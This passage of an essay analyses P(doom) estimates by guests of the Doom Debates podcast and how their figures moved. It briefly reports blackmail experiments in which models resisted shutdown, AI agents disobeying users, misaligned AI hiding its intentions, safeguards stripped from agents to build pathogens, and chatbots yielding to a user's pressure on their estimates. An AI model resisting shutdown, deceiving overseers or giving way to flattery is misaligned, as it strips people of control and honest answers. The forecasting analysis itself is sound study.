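The new inside view of 42.22% is only 4.7 points higher than the old one. The larger change was to the adjustments, two of which Robins dropped. He no longer counted past predictions of doom, because most came from cranks and religious zealots, whereas nuclear weapons and AI are the only fields whose own experts have warned that their work could end humanity. He also repeated Shapira's point about survivorship, but that point is weaker here because Robins's 2025 list of failed prophecies included mass famine and permanent global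 tyranny. People would have survived either to record it, so the failure of those predictions does carry some information.

Robins called his old trust in calm insiders "incredibly politically naive". Developers might see the danger but continue because they think the benefits are worth it, or because they can't stop while their rivals continue. He also noted that insiders were no longer calm. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow progress across the industry. If insiders' calm was evidence against doom, their alarm should be evidence for it, and Robins could have replaced his 0.6 with a number above 1. Leaving the number out makes sense if insiders' public behaviour is weak evidence either way.

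That left the superforecasters. In the latest survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. Robins gave them 60% of the weight and his own inside view 40%:

0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42

With the old inside view of 37.5%, the same calculation gives 15.53%. The change of method therefore accounts for about 12 points of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42%, and a year of AI news accounts for about 2. Robins also says most of the increase came from the method.

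The superforecasters' 0.88% is for the death of at least a tenth of humanity, not for extinction. Using a lower figure for extinction would hardly change the result, since even zero would give 16.9%. The difference in definition matters more for the choice of weight. Robins also counts outcomes where aligned AI leads to something other than peace, while the superforecasters' figure would exclude a lasting dictatorship that killed few people. To that extent, they disagree with him less than the gap between 0.88% and 42% suggests.

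He chose the 60% weight by judgment and calls it "largely arbitrary". He didn't go higher because he shares the usual doubt about applying tournament records to extinction, and because superforecasters have underestimated AI before. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. His P(doom) would have been 9.1% with the 80% weight he says he gave superforecasters in 2025, and 25.7% with a 40% weight.

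The averaging method affects the result even more than the weight does. Robins mentions that he could have adjusted his figure logarithmically. Averaging the log odds with the same 60% weight gives 4.9%. A straight average stays close to the larger number, while in a logarithmic one the gap between 1% and 10% counts about as much as the gap between 10% and 50%.

| How Robins could treat other people's views | Inside view 37.5% | Inside view 42.2% |
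|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| 60% weight on superforecasters, straight average | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Three factors as revised on the show | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Three original factors, applied to odds | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| 60% weight on superforecasters, average of log odds | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Three original factors, applied to the percentage | 3.4% | 3.8% |

The choice between the two inside views changes Robins's figure by at most five points, while the treatment of other people's views can change it elevenfold. He spent most of his two essays on the stops, but his final figure depends mainly on how much he trusts other people's views over his own.

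### Adelstein's five steps

Adelstein built his estimate while reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would certainly kill everyone. He listed five things that could prevent it, each with the probability that it works if the others do not:

1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training makes them safe enough by default (70%).
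3. Researchers find better methods that align them (70%).
4. AI misbehaves alarmingly before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down (60%).
5. Even a superintelligence is unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Doom requires all five safeguards to fail, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Adelstein had originally given the last safeguard a 30% chance of working, for a total of 2.3%, but lowered that chance to 20% after learning that an advanced model could probably run on a personal computer.

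Adelstein differs most from Robins on alignment by default. He compares training to rewarding a rat for some behaviour and shocking it for others, and points out that current models are mostly friendly. He discounts the blackmail experiments that lowered Robins's estimate from 40% to 15%, because Google DeepMind found that the models were confused about what they were supposed to do and stopped resisting shutdown when asked to. If Robins used Adelstein's 70% instead of his own 15%, the probability of his main route to doom would fall from 27.7% to 7.4%.

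Adelstein's 2.6% covers only the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He gives another 8% chance that people will use AI for something equally terrible, as Max Harms of Yudkowsky's institute notes in a reply to the review. If the two don't overlap, his total is 10.6%, just inside Shapira's range.

### Does multiplying many steps push the answer too low?

In the debate of 10 February 2026, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), Shapira suggested that Adelstein's chain was a "Type 2 Conjunction Fallacy". The usual name, the multiple-stage fallacy, comes from Yudkowsky. His example, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, was the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance was 1 in 64. After he had passed four stages, the same reasoning put his chance at 25%,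 while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to pass the rest.

Yudkowsky identified three errors that often occur together. People underestimate how much they would have learned by the time they reached a late stage, forget other routes to the same outcome, and prefer moderate probabilities, which make any outcome look unlikely if the list of stages is long enough.

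In a reply that Harms quotes, Adelstein says he did assume at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed. He agrees that Trump's early successes made the later ones likely, but thinks researchers could still align AI after default training had failed. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake, believing a long argument without considering how the chances of error in each part compound. His method is mathematically sound, because multiplying properly conditional probabilities gives an exact result however many steps there are.

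His numbers are less convincing. The second and third safeguards both depend on how hard alignment is, and if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than he expected. Yet he gives the better methods the same 70% chance of working as the ordinary ones. Lowering that second 70% to 40% doubles his total to 5.2%. If AI that has defeated both kinds of training is also good at hiding its intentions, the 60% chance of catching it should fall too, and at 40% the total would be 7.8%.

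Harms objects that Adelstein took an "outside view" of each step, treating every controversial claim as uncertain without examining the particular world that the earlier steps describe. The same habit can also produce high figures. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the total chance of doom is 63%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar error, in which a person lists many routes to an event, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up. Harms comes close to this error when he lists routes that Adelstein left out, such as a single rogue AI among many aligned ones or a slow loss of human influence. Each route deserves some probability, but listing them doesn't establish how much.

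The same criticism applies to Robins's stops. Shapira told him that the Doom Train's stops were not independent events and that a rigorous version might need 11,000 of them. If Robins estimated each of his 2025 figures without assuming anything about the others, the chance that all the stops on his main route fail together could be anything from zero to 70%, depending on how closely the failures are linked. His 27.7% is the result if they are independent. On the same reading, Adelstein's chain could give anything from zero to 30%. Robins did word some stops conditionally, asking for example whether people would stop a misaligned AI if one emerged, so his figure is better than a guess within that range.

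Robins's longer list produced a much higher inside-view estimate than Adelstein's five steps. The number of steps matters less than how many are given middling odds. Robins gave three stops 1% each, while Adelstein gave three of his five safeguards 60% or 70%. Robins also allowed for a second route to doom, which avoids part of the error that Yudkowsky described.

The charge fits Robins's three adjustments much better. They were moderate and overlapping, but he multiplied them as though they were separate, which cut his estimate by a factor of 11. By 2026 he had dropped two of them and kept the other at 0.4, the value he had settled on during the show.

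Adelstein also considered other people's estimates, which could raise or lower his own. He noted that Carl Shulman, a researcher he respects, puts P(doom) at 20%, and wondered whether he could be ten-to-one confident that this was unreasonable. Giving Shulman's figure a one-in-ten chance of being right would raise Adelstein's 2.6% to 4.3%. He resisted this increase because people with high estimates tend to hold unusual views on several of the steps, and because deferring to pessimists about earlier existential risks would have gone badly. If he instead used Robins's formula and gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight, his 2.6% would fall to 1.6%.

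## Guests whose answers changed: Noah Smith, Destiny and Michael Levitt

Shapira tries to change his guests' minds but rarely succeeds. In July 2025, he told the hosts of The Bayesian Conspiracy in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* that there is usually "a zero point update". He said his greatest victory so far was a guest who had gone up five percentage points in an episode not yet released. That was almost certainly Robins, who went from 3% to 8% on the show and has since reached 17.42%. Over the next eight months, Shapira announced that three more guests had changed their minds: the biophysicist Michael Levitt, the streamer Destiny and the economist Noah Smith.

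A guest's P(doom) can rise because he has learned something new about AI, because he now counts more outcomes as doom, or because an argument in the conversation persuaded him. Shapira hopes to persuade his guests, but a higher figure at the end of an episode doesn't prove that he has.

| Guest and event | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smith: human extinction | 0.1% | No separate figure |
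| Smith: collapse of civilization, later including extinction | "Maybe" 1%, as he recalled it afterwards | About 10% |
| Destiny: doom from AI | Under 1% within ten years | 5% within twenty years |

### Smith's tenfold rise

Smith writes Noahpinion, a newsletter with 441,000 subscribers. In his first debate with Shapira, released on 5 January 2026, he argued that people would still have plentiful, well-paid jobs in a world of superhuman AI. He also thought that a clever enough AI would make itself good, or at least unthreatening. His P(doom) was 0.1%. Smith (2025) had already written in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was not very afraid of superintelligence destroying humanity. He compared asking what it would do to ants five million years ago asking what humans would do to their anthills.

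He came back on 17 March with a figure of about 10%, in an episode called *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* His earlier 0.1% was for total extinction, while the 10% also covers the collapse of civilization. Smith said he would perhaps have put collapse at 1% before, and the title's "10x" fits only that number, since a rise from 0.1% would be hundredfold. A move from 1% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of 11, which is still a large change. But Smith gave the 1% from memory after he had changed his mind, and he hedged it with "maybe" and "or something".

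It is unclear how far Smith's figure for extinction alone has moved. In the 10% scenario he expects survivors, but he isn't sure whether they could rebuild, since people disagree about whether enough metal and fossil fuel is left in the right places. Shapira proposed 5% for a collapse that nobody could recover from. Smith declined to endorse a number, but Shapira later used the 5% to compare their views.

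Smith said he was still "pretty much where I am" on superintelligence itself, the danger Shapira cares about most, because such an AI would have so little reason to kill people.

Shapira then asked what Smith would have said a year earlier, and Smith answered, "Well, probably about ten percent, I think." Shapira said he had thought they were about to announce a big update. Smith said Shapira was bad at asking about conditional probabilities and explained that he would have gone to 10% a year earlier if someone had described today's AI agents to him. The figure was not his actual estimate at the time.

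By that explanation, Smith's figure rose because of new evidence. But Shapira also suggested that Smith had been so busy dismissing the scenarios of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he had neglected more ordinary ones, and Smith agreed. If so, he could have made part of that increase in 2025, without new evidence, by considering more ways for things to go wrong.

### Why obedient AI worries him

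Smith expects AI to pass through three stages, which he calls chatbot, genie and god. A chatbot only talks. A genie has great power and carries out orders for a long time without supervision, but it has no settled aims of its own. A god also has settled aims. He thinks the genie is the most dangerous because some of its users will want to do harm.

In 2023 he had argued that language models could not threaten humanity, since all they could do was talk to people. Smith, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, admits what he missed: computer code is a language too, and a model that learns it can write and run programs from start to finish. He had also expected that powerful agents would soon wander off their instructions or start to refuse them. Instead they kept to a human's objective for much longer than he had imagined. (He blamed the gloom of another recent post partly on a sick rabbit, but says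 his greater fear of catastrophe is real.)

His main fear is engineered disease. Someone who wants to kill a great many people could remove an AI agent's safeguards and have it do work that once required a team of specialists. In his second scenario, an agent does something similar because it misunderstood an instruction.

He worries less about a robot army, because AI would first need control of mines, chip factories and robot production. He also worries less about mass starvation, which could happen if the software in farm machinery failed after people had forgotten how to write code. He thinks farmers could probably use a rival company's AI to fix it.

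Smith, who isn't a biologist, told Shapira he would lower his figure if he saw evidence that such a disease will always be very hard to make, or that an agent's safeguards are very hard to remove. Researchers can investigate both without waiting for superintelligence, so his estimate is easier to test than most on the show.

### Why rogue AI reassures him

Smith says incidents of AI going rogue lower his P(doom), because an agent that sometimes ignores its user might also ignore one who wants to commit mass murder. He compares such an agent to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated an apparent American missile attack as a false alarm.

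Small failures also frighten people into taking precautions. According to Smith, American officials started watching sales of a common fertilizer only after Timothy McVeigh used it in a bomb, although anyone could have worked out the danger beforehand. Robins made a similar argument in August.

But Smith's second scenario is that an agent goes off track, so such incidents should raise that part of his figure. They can lower the total only if malicious users are much more dangerous than agents that go off track, as he believes.

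If disobedient AI lowers Smith's P(doom), obedient AI has to raise it, and that is roughly what happened between his two appearances. Shapira counts the same obedience as "Bayesian pennies" for the optimists. Both readings are reasonable, because Shapira fears AI with goals of its own, while Smith fears AI that faithfully pursues someone else's. A few more years of powerful, obedient agents should therefore bring their figures closer together.

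### Where the 10% came from

Smith's reasons for becoming more worried don't explain why he settled on 10%, a figure he reached by questioning chatbots. Several leading models first gave him estimates of about 1.5%. He then "badgered" them with one consideration after another until they reached 10%, and he couldn't get them much higher.

This is a poor way to check an estimate, because Smith pushed the chatbots only towards higher figures and chatbots often give way to a persistent user. Someone who argued as hard for optimism might have got them below 1%. Smith suspected that the models were reluctant to tell users that AI would kill them, and Shapira agreed that their answers might be biased downwards. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much to correct for the bias. The models at least gave the 1.5% figure before Smith had told them what he thought.

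He also looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, whose answers he remembered clustering around zero and around 10%. He concluded that people had "better act as if the ten percenters are right". That is a sensible rule for precautions, since ignoring a real danger could do far more harm than preparing for an imaginary one. But a person can follow it while believing the true figure is 2%.

Shapira can't claim much of the credit for Smith's change of mind, because Smith had published his new fears before he returned to the show. Their first debate may have started him thinking, but he credits AI agents and other people's forecasts. When Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for having expected agents, Smith said that his opinion of Yudkowsky had gone down. He thinks talk of superintelligence has made it harder to interest policymakers in any AI danger, and he said people he meets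 in Washington begin by checking that he isn't "with the Yudkowsky people".

He did end up closer to Shapira in one way, since he now thinks people aren't scared enough. A couple of years ago, he said, he would have called their level of fear about right. He thought policy needs to move in essentially the same direction whether P(doom) is 10% or 50%, although he didn't know whether a pause was the right one.

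### Destiny goes to 5%

Steven Bonnell, who streams political debates as Destiny, came on the podcast in February 2026 without a strong opinion. At the start of *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, he put the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years at under 1%, and the chance of an event that left less than a tenth of humanity alive at under 5%. When Shapira asked about an immoral, superhuman AI disempowering humanity in the next ten years, he again said under 1%.

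Destiny then accepted most of Shapira's argument. He agreed that AI could far surpass people, that it could probably find a way to destroy them, and that intelligence wouldn't give it human morality. He kept his figure low because he hadn't yet seen anything frightening, and he said he was going by "vibes". An hour in, Shapira asked one last time, now about the next twenty years, and Destiny said 5%.

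Part of the rise comes from the longer period. A risk of 1% per decade comes to 2% over two decades, or more if AI is more capable in the second decade. Destiny may also have been using a broader definition of doom by the end. He began by taking it to mean that no humans remain, but then spent an hour discussing loss of control, which some people could survive.

Destiny did not name any argument that had changed his answer. He said he was at 5% because he hadn't "seen that event yet", the same reason he had given for staying under 1%. In his closing statement, he said that conceptually he was still pretty much where he had been.

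Destiny's answer most likely changed because Shapira asked him to estimate the probability of the alarming event he was waiting for, and told him he had to "multiply that probability in". Destiny first wanted to say under 5%, then reasoned his way up to 15–25% within five to ten years. He gave humanity a 90% chance of keeping control after such a warning.

Those answers imply a 1.5–2.5% chance of a warning followed by doom, already more than he had allowed for the whole decade. If the risk continues at that rate, it comes to about 3–5% over twenty years. His final figure was therefore close to what his earlier answers implied. In that case, Shapira's modest achievement was to persuade him to make his answers consistent.

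A less flattering possible explanation is that the guest may have said 5% to be friendly and end the matter. Shapira had asked for a number several times and suggested 1%, then "a few percent", as a reasonable minimum. He cheered at the answer and called 5% the "lower edge" of his sane zone, which normally starts at 10%. A few minutes later he conceded that 5% might still be outside it.

### What Levitt conceded

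Levitt, a professor at Stanford, shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of molecules. Shapira (2025), in *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument*, says Levitt arrived on 5 December as an optimist, admitted he had not thought of Shapira's counterarguments before, and updated his beliefs during the conversation. Shapira's description gives no P(doom) figure for Levitt from before or after the conversation.

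A clean before-and-after comparison is unlikely in any case, because Shapira presented the argument for doom about 23 minutes in and didn't reach the P(doom) segment until minute 34, when Levitt had already heard the case. It is safest to say that Levitt conceded a point, since someone can admit that an objection is new to him and change his estimate by a lot, a little or not at all.

Neither Levitt nor Destiny had studied the arguments closely, and people hearing a case for the first time have the most room to change their minds. Their reactions show that Shapira's argument impresses intelligent newcomers, but they are weaker evidence that it is right, because newcomers are less likely to know the best counterarguments.

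### How often guests move, and for how long

Two other guests have returned without any advertised change in their P(doom). Steven Byrnes came back on 10 March 2026 to explain why the next generation of AI won't be as friendly as Claude, and Mike Israetel returned on 12 May to debate whether AI will kill everyone. Shapira's episode listings give no figure for either man. He put the change in the title for Robins, Destiny and Smith, so he would probably have done the same for a large change by Byrnes or Israetel, but he could easily have left out a small one.

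Counting Levitt, that makes four advertised changes in about 170 episodes. Many of those episodes had no guest to persuade, but even if only half did, the rate is under 5%, which fits Shapira's impression that changes are rare. All four changes were toward his view. Downward moves may be missing from the count, because a guest going from 2% to 1% would make a much less exciting title.

Eneasz Brodski, a co-host of The Bayesian Conspiracy, gave Shapira a reason not to expect guests to change their minds much on air. Brodski used to believe in God and argue for God's existence online, and he changed his mind over several months rather than in any one conversation. If people usually change their minds this way, a host who asks again after an hour will hear the same answer even when the conversation has begun to change the guest's mind. Smith's figure rose within ten weeks of his first episode's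 release, which fits Brodski's pattern, although Smith credits other causes.

A quick change in a guest's answer can also fade quickly. Robins's gut feeling had slipped to 5% before his episode ended, and the later rise he reported came mainly from a new method. Destiny gave his two answers about an hour apart, too short a time to show whether the second would last.

He said his P(doom) would go up "twenty or thirty points almost instantly" if he saw AI carry out a serious hack or cause physical destruction. If he thinks the hacking incidents that Robins cited in August are serious enough, his P(doom) would be 25–35% by his own rule. Smith's reasoning leads to the opposite result, because each agent that disobeys its user slightly reassures him.
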